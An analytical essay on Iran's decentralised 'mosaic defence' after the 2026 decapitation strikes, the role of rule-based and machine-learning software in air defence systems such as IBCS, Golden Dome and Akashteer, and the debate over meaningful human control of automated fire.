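On 28 February 2026 the attackers struck three meetings in Tehran at once. Noël and Tenenbaum write that 40 senior figures died within 40 seconds, and that no earlier decapitation had matched this scale. The strikes killed Khamenei, the new IRGC head Mohammad Pakpour and the defence minister Aziz Nasirzadeh. Abdolrahim Mousavi, who had replaced Bagheri at the General Staff, also died in the war. The IRGC's leaders suffered most, while the attackers largely spared the regular army's commanders.

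Iran had been preparing to fight without central command since 2005. Its planners had watched Saddam Hussein's centralised army collapse in 26 days in 2003 and wanted a force that could keep fighting if it lost the capital. They called this "mosaic defence". From 2008 the IRGC divided itself into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence, supplies and militia battalions, and later with missiles and drones. It authorised their commanders in advance to act on general instructions. Iran also named three to seven replacements in advance for each sensitive post.

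In *Mosaic Defence* (2026), Prashant Mohan, a retired Indian air vice marshal, found no strong public evidence that Iran had rehearsed the full arrangement before needing it. He also warns that Iranian officials praise the system partly to persuade enemies that killing leaders is useless.

The succession worked, although informally at first. Ahmad Vahidi led the IRGC in practice from the day Pakpour died but was not formally appointed until 10 August, according to *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. Ali Abdollahi took over the General Staff in March. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, although Israel's defence minister had already said that any successor would be a target.

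#### Fire without orders from Tehran

Missile and drone attacks across the Middle East went on for weeks. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reported Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying that units were acting in an "independent and somewhat isolated" way, on general instructions given in advance. Robert Tollast of RUSI told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders, but still needed some kind of command infrastructure. He suggested they might be using field telephones or messengers.

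Launches fell sharply after the first few days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the loss of leaders may have contributed, particularly to the initial drop. It also cites the destruction of launchers, 70 per cent of which Israel said it had disabled by the 16th day, and possible rationing of what remained. Mohan cites an analyst who saw coordinated salvos give way to sporadic launches. ISW judges that the killings in both wars probably made it harder for Iranian forces to coordinate and respond. The killings therefore seem to have made Iran's attacks less organised without stopping them.

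Delegation also reduced Tehran's control over its forces, which Iran's planners may have been willing to accept. From 1 March, Iranian drones hit the Omani ports of Duqm and Salalah and tankers off Muscat, killing about 15 people. Araghchi said Tehran had not chosen Oman as a target and blamed units acting on earlier instructions. The General Staff denied giving any order. The attacks continued. Araghchi may have been blaming local commanders for attacks the government wanted, but if he was telling the truth, Tehran could not quickly stop units it had allowed to act on their own.

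### Iran's air defences after the second decapitation

Almost everything written about mosaic defence concerns missiles, drones and ground forces. It is unclear from published descriptions whether the 31 provincial commands controlled air defence batteries or could authorise them to fire. The evidence that Iran delegated air defence in the same way is therefore weak.

Iran also kept the head of its air defences for a second time. According to Iran International, Elhami had taken over both the joint headquarters and the army's Air Defence Force in December. Although the attackers had killed the supreme leader and much of the IRGC's high command, Elhami was inspecting army and IRGC positions on 4 April, five weeks into the war.

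American and Israeli forces again concentrated on radars and missiles. By Noël and Tenenbaum's count, they struck at least 11 air defence systems on the first day. They fired about 275 anti-radiation missiles in the first four days. Long War Journal's *US and Israel race to defeat Iranian missiles and drones* reported that the US general Dan Caine claimed "local air superiority" early in the war. But the attackers had to keep suppressing air defences throughout the campaign, and they never made the lower altitudes safe. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, the English summary of the study, attributes this to short-range and heat-seeking weapons.

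Comparing the three rounds of fighting makes it hard to see the killing of commanders as decisive.

| | October 2024 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One night | 12 days | 40 days |
| Senior Iranian commanders killed | None | About 20 | Dozens of leaders, including Khamenei |
| Head of national air defence | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Crewed attacking aircraft shot down by Iran | None known | None | At least two |

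The two aircraft were an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack jet, according to Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*, which also lists 45 MQ-9 drones. These figures exclude the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait. Iran's batteries did better in 2026 than in 2025, even though more commanders were killed in 2026, which suggests that decapitation was not what silenced them.

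But the improvement was small. The attackers flew nearly 19,000 sorties in 40 days, so if both jets fell in that period, Iran shot down one crewed aircraft for about every 9,500 sorties. The longer war also gave its crews more chances to shoot down aircraft. The table cannot show what would have happened if Elhami and the army's other air defence commanders had died too.

Iranian totals are much higher. On 4 April Elhami claimed that Iran had shot down several advanced fighters and more than 160 drones, according to CGTN's *Iran says ready to target enemy advanced fighter jets, drones* (2026). Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran's indigenous air defense systems shot down over 200 enemy aircraft* (2026) that by September the air defence commander's figure was more than 200 enemy aircraft. The totals may cover different periods, and most of the aircraft were probably drones.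 The American losses reported by Task & Purpose support only part of these claims.

The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies attributes Iran's better results largely to a new way of tracking aircraft. Drawing on Israeli reporting, it describes a network of dispersed cameras and heat sensors whose data Iran combined by computer. The sensors emit no radar signals, so anti-radiation missiles cannot home in on them. The size of the network is unknown. If this account is right, the network restored some of the air picture that crews had lost with their radars, which would have helped whoever held the authority to fire.

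CAPSS cautioned in March 2026 that the poor performance of Iran's defences did not prove that the attackers had destroyed all its equipment or that its whole command system had collapsed. It considered it immaterial whether bombs or electronic attack had made the system unusable. The cause does not matter when judging whether the attack worked, but it does when deciding how to protect an air defence force, because spare commanders cannot help a battery whose radar is being jammed.

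### Why delegation suits missile crews better

A missile crew ordered to hit an airbase needs its coordinates, which stay the same for years, so an order issued before a war can remain usable after everyone who wrote it is dead. Air defence crews cannot be given their targets in advance, because the aircraft may not have taken off when the orders arrive.

A simple calculation shows how fast information about a moving target loses its value. Suppose a battery receives one report of an aircraft's position and then loses contact. If the aircraft flies at speed *v* and could have turned in any direction, after *t* seconds it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

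π(*vt*)².

The speeds in this table are illustrative.

| Age of the report | Airbase | Drone at 80 m/s | Jet at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 km² | 2 km² | 20 km² |
| 1 minute | 0 km² | 72 km² | 707 km² |
| 10 minutes | 0 km² | 7,200 km² | 71,000 km² |

The search area grows with the square of the report's age, so a report six times as old leaves 36 times as much sky to search. A crew that knows the aircraft's heading can search less, and one with its own radar can detect the aircraft again itself. But switching on the radar exposes the battery, as Iraq's crews found in 1991. This may also help explain why Iran did better against drones than jets, since a slow drone stays near its last reported position for longer.

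Missile crews can also choose when to fire. They can stay in a tunnel until the sky seems clear, come out, fire and hide again, so a crew that waits six hours for a messenger may still carry out its mission. An air defence crew has to be ready whenever the attacker arrives, and if it has only a minute or two to act, an order sent by messenger would come too late.

Air defence crews and missile crews need different information to avoid a mistake. An air defence crew has to know which aircraft are friendly or civilian at that moment, and it loses much of that knowledge when it loses contact. Iran had few aircraft of its own in the air in 2026, so crews deciding for themselves were less likely to shoot down a friendly one. A missile crew's target is unlikely to change identity, but the politics can change, for example if a government agrees to a ceasefire or wants to spare a neutral neighbour.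 The attacks on Oman may show what happens when that news does not reach the crew.

This contrast does not hold for every weapon. Missile crews aiming at a moving ship also need recent information, and delegation can work well for short-range air defence, as it does for the US Army's Avenger teams. Iran's defences held out longest at the lower altitudes where such weapons operate.

### Iran's reforms

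By August 2026 the United States and Iran were at war again, and Iran was centralising its top command. On 10 August Mojtaba Khamenei told Abdollahi to finish merging the General Staff with the Central Headquarters. His father had separated the two in 2016. ISW thinks Iran wanted faster decisions and better coordination between the army and the IRGC, and was responding to lessons from the two earlier wars.

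A central staff could help the air defences if it gave army and IRGC batteries a better shared picture of the sky. On 2 December Abdollahi praised those who protect Iran's airspace, in a state television report headlined *Iran has achieved effective air defense capabilities* (2026). The merger may well speed up decisions, but it also leaves an attacker with one headquarters to destroy instead of two.

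## What AI does in current air defence systems

The cameras and heat sensors that reportedly helped Iran in 2026 would have been little use without computers to combine their data into tracks. Armed forces and manufacturers now call almost any such software artificial intelligence, but the label covers two techniques that fail in different ways. In rule-based automation, programmers write the conditions themselves, for example that an object above a certain speed on a certain path counts as a missile. In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as radar returns from drones and birds, and the program adjusts a statistical model until it classifies them accurately.

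Air defence relied on written rules for decades before machine learning was practical, and Patriot's automatic mode of the 1980s worked that way. People can read such rules and find faults in them. After the Tornado's loss in 2003, for example, British investigators could object that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. A trained model contains no list of criteria to read, so engineers find its mistakes mainly by testing it on more examples. They are unlikely to have the right examples from an enemy before a war.

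Writers often apply the label "AI" loosely. Manara Magazine's *Iran-Israel Conflict Raises Questions on Effectiveness of AI-Integrated Air Defence Systems* counts Arrow, Israel's system against long-range ballistic missiles, as AI-integrated. Its evidence on Arrow's control centre comes from trade pages, one dated 2014, that describe manual and fully automatic modes and an ability to handle several missiles at once. These features don't require machine learning. The article also suggests that irregular Iranian attacks may defeat software built around recurring patterns. That could happen, but most of the strain the article documents comes from a shortage of interceptors.

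### Six tasks for software

| Task | With written rules | What machine learning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Report any return that stands out from background noise | Separate small drones from birds and ground clutter |
| Classification | Compare speed, height and path with stored limits | Weigh many features together, including camera images |
| Threat ranking | Sort tracks by time to impact and by what they threaten | Predict where a manoeuvring object is going |
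| Matching weapons to targets | Calculate the split of shots with the lowest expected loss | Find a good split faster, or estimate the chance of a hit |
| Guidance | Steer towards a predicted meeting point | Recognise the target in a camera image and follow it |
| Advice to commanders | Show alerts and standard options | Summarise reports, and draft and compare plans |

Machine learning is most clearly useful for detection and classification, because small drones look much like birds on radar and no single speed or height separates them. Engineers can record many friendly aircraft and birds, but they have few recordings of an enemy's newest missiles and must partly rely on simulation. Models trained on this data are therefore likely to be weakest at identifying the objects that matter most.

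Better detection does not help when a defence fails after detecting its target. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), by two supporters of the US missile shield, gives three examples. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not tell what they were for, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US post in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with missiles that cost about a hundred times as much as their targets. Software might have helped to tell the two drones apart in Jordan or to choose cheaper weapons at sea, but the commander at Langley needed legal authority to act.

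Advising commanders is the newest of the six uses. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia, distinguishes predictive models, which estimate something from data, from generative ones, which produce text or plans. It cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside a platform for planning strikes on Iran. It warns that generative models may have a poor grasp of military policy, and that the speed of the machines may end up driving people's decisions. In September 2026, the U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* described a two-week experiment in which AI handled heavy data processing so that operators could decide faster.

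Neither example is specific to air defence. Generative models seem better suited to deciding where batteries should go than whether one should fire, because a planner has hours to check a draft and can discard it, while a missile crew with 12 seconds left would hardly have time to read one.

### Which interceptor goes to which target

Matching weapons to targets is an old mathematical problem, called weapon-target assignment. The task is to choose the numbers of shots, *x*ᵢⱼ, that make this sum as small as possible:

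Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

In this formula, *i* numbers the threats and *j* the weapons. *V*ᵢ is the value of what the defenders lose if threat *i* gets through, *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot from weapon *j* destroys threat *i*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of shots weapon *j* fires at threat *i*. No weapon can fire more shots than it has. The term in brackets is the chance that one shot misses. Raising it to the power *x*ᵢⱼ gives the chance that all those shots miss, and Π multiplies these chances across all the weapons. Σ adds up the expected losses from all the threats.

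Suppose two threats are approaching, valued at 10 and 4, and the defenders have three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting.

| Shots at the threat valued 10 | Shots at the threat valued 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

When the interceptors are identical, as they are here, software can find the best split by assigning them one at a time to whichever threat the next shot saves most against. The first shot at the larger threat saves 7, the first at the smaller saves 2.8, and a second at the larger saves 2.1. This method can miss the best answer when the weapons are of different kinds. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.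 Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to ten threats in about 7 × 10²⁰ ways, including those that hold some interceptors back. Practical software therefore often uses a good assignment that it can find in time, even if it may not be the best.

#### The decision inside the numbers

The software in this example divides the interceptors between the two threats, but it relies on someone's earlier judgement that one loss would be two and a half times as bad as the other. That judgement largely determines which threat gets a second interceptor. If a staff officer enters the two values the wrong way round, the software sends one interceptor at the more dangerous threat and two at the other. The screen shows an expected loss of 2.1, but the real figure is 3.36, which is 60 per cent higher. An operator who checks the calculation won't find the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct for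 the values entered.

A change in value that nobody would notice can also leave a threat unopposed. With the smaller threat valued at 4, raising the larger from 44 to 45 moves the third interceptor to the larger threat and leaves none for the smaller. If the smaller threat is heading for a town, whoever entered 45 has decided not to defend that town, perhaps months before the attack. *Decisions without deciders*, a commentary in The Space Review, makes the wider point that software now allocates military resources within milliseconds under rules that people wrote long before. An operator who approves the allocation also approves those rules, probably without seeing them.

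The formula includes no penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft, because it treats every track on the list as a threat. It assigns no value to saving an interceptor for the next raid. It also assumes that shots miss independently of one another, but two interceptors sent after a false track will both miss.

The expected loss falls from 2.1 to about 1.5 if the defenders fire one interceptor at each threat, watch the result and then fire the third at whichever surviving threat would do more damage. In 49 per cent of cases both first shots hit, and the defenders keep the third interceptor. The crew may not have time to assess the first shots, so automation that saves a few seconds earlier in the engagement can save interceptors.

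### IBCS: one network for the US Army's weapons

The US Army is replacing the separate command systems it built for each of its air defence weapons with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). One analyst thought IBCS could have saved the F-15Es over Kuwait. The Army approved it for full-rate production in April 2023, according to Georgia Tech's research institute, which has worked on the network since 2004 (GTRI, 2025). By April 2026 the Army had a couple of IBCS control posts on the Pacific island of Guam, Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). He said the Army expected to send most of the island's new defences there in 2027 and 2028, after flight tests in New Mexico.

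An engineer at GTRI, a developer of IBCS that has received about $86 million for the work, calls the system the "brain" that decides which sensors and weapons are best for an engagement. This description does not specify whether the software's choice takes effect automatically or waits for approval. Under the Army's 2020 manual, the authority to fire rests with commanders and the crews to whom they delegate it. Joining launchers to a network does not by itself change that, but an officer who once released a missile from one battery may be able to release one from any launcher in range.

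None of this requires machine learning. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Lozano set out a plan to add more AI. The Army would first list what soldiers do at each IBCS terminal and launcher, then identify the data that lead them to act. It would write a "decision rubric" for assessing those data, then program AI to process them. Lozano wanted remotely operated and autonomous units to be ready after 2027.

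The order is sensible because it makes the Army write down its judgements before automating them. But a rubric drawn from routine work will cover routine cases best. In Hawley's account of Patriot, drilled crews and software both coped until something unfamiliar happened, so the most useful part of the rubric may be the list of situations in which the software must stop and request human input.

#### Losing a radar and losing the network

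IBCS protects a battery well against the loss of its own radar, because the battery's launchers can use tracks from other radars. In a flight test in July 2021, the Army used it to intercept a target imitating a cruise missile while another target jammed the radars. This protection depends on the network itself continuing to work. GTRI reports that the most promising way to integrate THAAD, the longer-range missile system, is to connect its radars and launchers to IBCS individually, replacing their existing command system.

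Suppose each of three radars has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the others.

| How the launchers get their tracks | Network up all the time | Network up half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own radar only | 80% | 80% |
| Any of the three radars, through the network | 99% | 50% |
| Through the network, with own radar as a fallback | 99% | 90% |

The second arrangement is better than the first only if the network works more than about 81 per cent of the time. Keeping the fallback is best however often the network works, but it requires buying and maintaining a control post at each battery and training a crew to fight with it.

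Neither GTRI's description nor Lozano's testimony covers what soldiers at a launcher may do after the network is lost. The Army's published lost-contact rule lets the fire unit's commander decide whether to fire. That authority may be of little use if the commander no longer has a control post that can run a radar and a launcher together.

### Golden Dome: a movable level of automation

Golden Dome is a planned shield for the whole United States against drones and ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. The Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November 2026 that its command system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the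 Pentagon has published few details to support this claim.

DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. Larger tests depended on funding that Congress had not yet approved. The programme's own estimate of its cost is about $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out Trump's order in full.

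General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told senators in April that AI would interpret more data and so produce a better fire control solution, the calculation of how and when to hit a target. He described the command software as a "glue layer" that connects older command systems machine to machine. Matching interceptors to missiles would be the hardest task. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that an interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit brings it within range. In a large attack, software would have only seconds to assign interceptors to missiles, choose which missiles to leave for later layers, and identify which apparent launches are decoys.

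#### Who would approve the shots

Guetlein gave the clearest public answer on 14 September 2026, when he said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat speeds up. Others want to go further. In the view of Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, the command system must decide without human input because of the timelines (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). A contractor named Wald proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop, and thought AI could cut the number of people needed to control fire from a dozen to two (Defense One, 2025).

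Porter's argument is strong for interceptors in orbit. In an illustrative case, a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive, which leaves 15 seconds for all human decisions. The argument is weaker for interceptors on the ground, because an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour and its engine burns for only the first few minutes. A single rule for the whole shield would therefore either make the orbiting interceptors too slow or give up decision time that the ground-based ones still have.

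Guetlein's formula also does not specify what the person in the loop approves. That person could approve each shot, or could authorise fire against a whole raid once, after which software assigns every interceptor. The second option is much faster and still keeps a person in the loop in a sense, but that person would have no say over an individual track that turned out to be a satellite launch.

Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would change the setting. Somebody has to judge that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary might learn what triggers the change. The two recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, as Israel's civil defence command does with warnings that sound automatically when radar detects a launch. The rehearsal is worth copying, but automated fire is riskier than an automated warning, because a false siren sends people to shelters, while a mistaken engagement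 may destroy a friendly spacecraft or aircraft.

Guetlein said in September that the programme's first priority was defence against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A surprise attack on the country's leaders would probably come in peacetime, when the system is set to its highest level of human control, and its targets might include the people authorised to change that setting. Either officers elsewhere must already have some authority to fire, as Eisenhower arranged for air defence in 1956, or the software must be able to raise its own level of automation. The Pentagon has not said publicly which it intends.

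#### Parts that can work alone

When senators asked about jamming and cyber attack, Guetlein said that the design had no single point of failure and that, where possible, parts of it could operate "at the tactical edge" independently of the rest. Earlier in the same hearing, though, he had said that American weapons overseas have to be able to fight alone, whereas at home the military could network its defences and rely less on that ability.

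The two statements are compatible if only some parts remain independent, but it is not clear which. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) goes further and says that all components can operate independently. The stated reason is that the Pentagon could then replace one without rebuilding the rest. That is useful for procurement, but it does not show that a battery could find and identify targets by itself. There is no public answer on whether an isolated crew, or an isolated interceptor in orbit, would be allowed to fire.

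### Akashteer: faster decisions at the front

India's Akashteer links the army's air defence radars, control posts, guns and missiles. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, builds it under a March 2023 contract worth about 20 billion rupees. India had received 107 of a planned 455 units by November 2024 and expected the rest by March 2027.

Akashteer combines radar data into one air picture and distributes it to units that previously relied much more on voice reports. It also connects to the Indian Air Force's command network, which helps units avoid friendly fire because the air force knows where its aircraft are. Official descriptions give little idea of how much machine learning the software contains. Indian reports often call it AI-powered, but automatic reporting and shared tracks do not need machine learning.

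According to the Indian government, people still hold the authority to fire, and Akashteer is meant to move that authority down to units at the front. The army says a shared air picture lets it delegate engagement decisions to these units while protecting friendly aircraft. Units that decide for themselves usually act faster but less safely, because they know less than their headquarters. The shared picture avoids this trade-off only while units keep receiving it.

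Akashteer's main combat test was the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Indian government said afterwards that the system had helped to stop every incoming projectile. That claim was too strong, because Indian military spokespeople had reported limited damage at several air bases, though the defences may still have performed well. Akashteer's contribution is also hard to judge, since the air force's network and many guns and missiles took part.

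Official descriptions mention backup communications in case a link breaks, but they do not give the rule a unit follows if it loses contact. A frontline unit used to deciding quickly with a full air picture would be in a dangerous position if it lost that picture but kept the authority to fire. Outsiders cannot tell whether the army withdraws that authority when the picture is lost.

### Ukraine: cheap weapons with their own cameras

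Ukraine has had to stop large numbers of Shahed attack drones, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, without spending a costly missile on each. One method was to detect them by sound, and the US general James Hecker said in 2024 that Ukraine had spread nearly 10,000 acoustic sensors across the country. Computers turned the sounds into tracks for mobile gun teams, who aimed and fired the guns themselves.

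By 2025 Ukraine was also using interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that ram a Shahed or explode beside it. That year President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of at least 1,000 a day. Typically, radar gives the target's rough position, and a pilot on the ground flies the interceptor towards it and looks for it through the drone's camera. On some models, software then locks on to the target in the image and steers for the last few hundred metres. Designs change within months, so the division of work between pilot and software may have shifted since 2025.

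The pilot of an interceptor drone decides whether to attack, usually after seeing the target, which is a better check than most missile crews have. The software mainly keeps following a target the pilot has already chosen. This is valuable under Russian jamming, because an interceptor that loses its radio link is likely to miss unless it has this guidance to finish the attack. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, much as a soldier cannot recall a Stinger after launch.

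Gun turrets can automate more of the work. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun that automatically finds, tracks and aims at drones. Its developers said that it cost about $150,000 and that a prototype had shot down several Shaheds. These claims come from people who were raising money to build more turrets. Public descriptions emphasise that the turret needs little human involvement, but do not make clear whether an operator confirms each target, or whether the turret holds fire or continues by itself if it loses contact with the operator.

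Requiring human confirmation before firing need not make a gun much less effective. A Shahed flying at 50 metres per second straight over a gun with a reach of 1 km stays in range for about 40 seconds. Human gunners struggle to aim far enough ahead of a small target in the dark, but software can do the aiming while a person decides whether to fire. Time runs short if ten drones arrive together or if one operator watches ten turrets.

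Ukraine can also accept more automatic fire than most countries because it closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022. A turret that fires at anything shaped like a small aircraft endangers Ukraine's own drones and pilots, but not airliners. Near a working airport in Poland or Germany, the same turret would need reliable live data on civil air traffic and a rule for what to do if that data stopped arriving.

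## Meaningful human control: the arguments and the rules

Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much a person must know and do before a weapon such as an automatic gun turret fires. The central term, *meaningful human control*, has no agreed definition, but most versions require people to have enough information, time and power over each use of force to be responsible for it.

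### What the term requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after a treaty provision that obliges states to check whether their new weapons are lawful. It argued that a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable. It also argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

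Meaningful human control requires more than a person in the loop. Under the conditions usually listed, the operator must understand how the weapon picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be able to stop the attack. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

The crews in the mistaken shootdowns lacked different things on this list. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado did not understand the software's weaknesses, while the captain of the *Vincennes* and the operator near Tehran lacked accurate information about their targets. All three shootdowns would have complied with a rule that required only a human decision before firing.

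Accountability is the easiest condition to meet formally, because an order can name the person who answers for each shot. Giving that person enough information and time to deserve the blame is harder. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who is blamed without enough of either a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Twenty-eight systems already in service

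Much of the debate concerns future machines, but Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces already used. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world, then examined how people and machines had worked together in four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns: Aegis, Patriot, the Buk that hit Flight MH17 and the Tor that hit PS752.

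Bode and Watts call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex" and conclude that human control over these weapons has become meaningless in two senses. In some engagements, the operator cannot deliberate because the system is too fast and the task too complex. Armed forces have also handed more and more functions to machines over the decades, moving operators from active control to passive supervision.

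Bode and Watts's most original claim is that military practice has changed norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate. No government announced that a veto and a few seconds were enough, but armed forces kept buying and using systems that gave operators no more than that. Bode and Watts argue that this has made a reduced human role seem normal. If they are right, diplomats negotiating a standard of control are starting from one that practice has already lowered.

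The catalogue is only partial evidence for this, since a list of features is a poor guide to how crews use a weapon. Bode and Watts also chose their four systems because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision works. Automation was more to blame in some cases than in others. Patriot fits the argument well, but the *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct data from their computers, and the Tor operator had too little help from machines.

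Patriot's history supports the claim about norms in the case of missiles but not aircraft. The US Army at first advised against using automatic mode. It later came to use that mode routinely against ballistic missiles, but made the advice a firm rule for aircraft. Bode and Watts acknowledge that some operating practices changed after the failures, but they consider these changes tactical and want a more basic rethink.

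They propose that international law should require operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices. Operators should also be able to abort. They consider training necessary but not sufficient, because some systems don't give even well-trained operators what they need to do these things.

### Reasons to ask less of the operator

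Speed is the most familiar objection to a strict standard. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only 12 in that time. If every shot needs approval, the other eight go unopposed. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in February 2024 that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024).

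A human check can also make the results worse. Fogarty thought the captain of the *Vincennes* might not have fired if he had relied only on what Aegis showed. More generally, someone who reviews a machine's proposed shots will stop some mistaken ones and some correct ones. Ignoring other costs, the review is worth having only if

*q* × *a* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *M*.

Here *q* is the share of proposed shots that are mistaken. The reviewer stops a mistaken shot with probability *a* and a correct one with probability *b*. *F* is the harm of a mistaken hit, and *M* is the harm of letting a real attacker through.

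Suppose an operator who answers a prompt stops half of the mistaken shots and a tenth of the correct ones. Under an approval rule, an unanswered prompt also stops the shot, whether or not it was mistaken. The table shows how many times worse a mistaken hit must be than a missed attacker for the review to be worthwhile.

| Share of proposed shots that are mistaken | Operator answers every prompt | Operator answers half the prompts |
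|---|---|---|
| 2 in 11, as with Patriot in 2003 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 73 |

The case for human approval is therefore strong where false alarms make up many of the proposed shots and the operator can keep up, but weak where nearly every alarm is real and the attackers come all at once. The example also assumes that the operator stops half of the mistaken shots, which requires some independent way to recognise them. An operator who sees only the software's symbol would probably stop fewer.

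Defenders of automatic fire add that their weapons are less dangerous to civilians than other autonomous weapons, because a missile has nobody on board, a battery or warship defends a limited area, and a ballistic missile's path looks little like an airliner's. This is true if the target really is a missile, but the Tornado's crew died because software had classified their aircraft as one. The argument therefore depends on the classification that the operator was supposed to check. Even when the classification is correct, debris from the interception can kill people below.

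### Control that varies with the weapon

The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to build these differences into a rule. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they reject a single standard for all weapons and propose that the required control should depend on the weapon and where its users employ it. They draw on a scale of five levels by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

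1. A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Patriot's manual mode works at the first level if the operator picks the target unaided and at the third if the operator confirms the computer's recommendation. Automatic mode works at the fourth level.

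At every level of control, Amoroso and Tamburrini require humans to act as a safeguard against unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, to bear legal responsibility, and, as moral agents, to make the decisions that affect people's lives. They would apply the stricter levels by default, because nobody can fully predict how an autonomous weapon will behave. States could allow less control only for specific exceptions listed in an international agreement, and a defensive system that fires at incoming missiles is an obvious candidate.

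This is more practical than a uniform standard, and the table above supports its basic idea. Its weakness is that states would have to agree on the list of exceptions, and on what happens when a listed weapon encounters something other than an incoming missile.

### Three hard cases

#### An incoming ballistic missile

An operator with about 12 seconds can hardly question the machine's targeting decision, so Bode and Watts's conditions, read strictly, would rule out automatic fire even against a real missile. Supporters of automatic mode could answer that people exercise control earlier, when they place the battery, set the classification criteria and decide when to switch the mode on. Bode and Watts accept that these decisions matter, but they think control at the moment of use is decisive.

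Here the argument from speed is more convincing. A veto that nobody has time to use properly adds little protection, while a requirement for approval could let the missile through. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme could allow automatic fire as a listed exception. But Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 after reporting a ballistic missile that did not exist. The exception should therefore depend on narrow criteria and reliable information about friendly aircraft nearby, which commanders have to arrange before the attack.

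#### An unidentified aircraft near an airport

Nearly everything flying near an airport is harmless, so most proposed shots would be false alarms, and one mistake could kill hundreds of people. A slower target also leaves more time to ask a person for authorisation. The case for automatic fire fails near an airport because it assumes there are few civilians in the defended area.

Bode and Watts's conditions are the right ones for this case, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would lead to much the same result. But PS752 showed that having a person at the console is not enough. A rule about human control should also require a live source of information on civil flights, because that requirement is the most likely to save the passengers.

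#### A crew out of contact

The Tor operator near Tehran selected the target and fired without any automatic mode, so he was at the strictest of Sharkey's levels. But the scale measures how a person and a weapon divide the work, not whether the person has useful information. A crew that loses its network can therefore lose most of its control over whom it kills, even while it keeps complete control of its launcher.

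Bode and Watts's condition about understanding the situation covers this case. A crew that no longer understands the situation should hold fire unless it can identify the target on its own. That rule is close to Iran's in 2020 and just as vulnerable to jamming. The argument from speed helps little here because the crew's problem is missing information.

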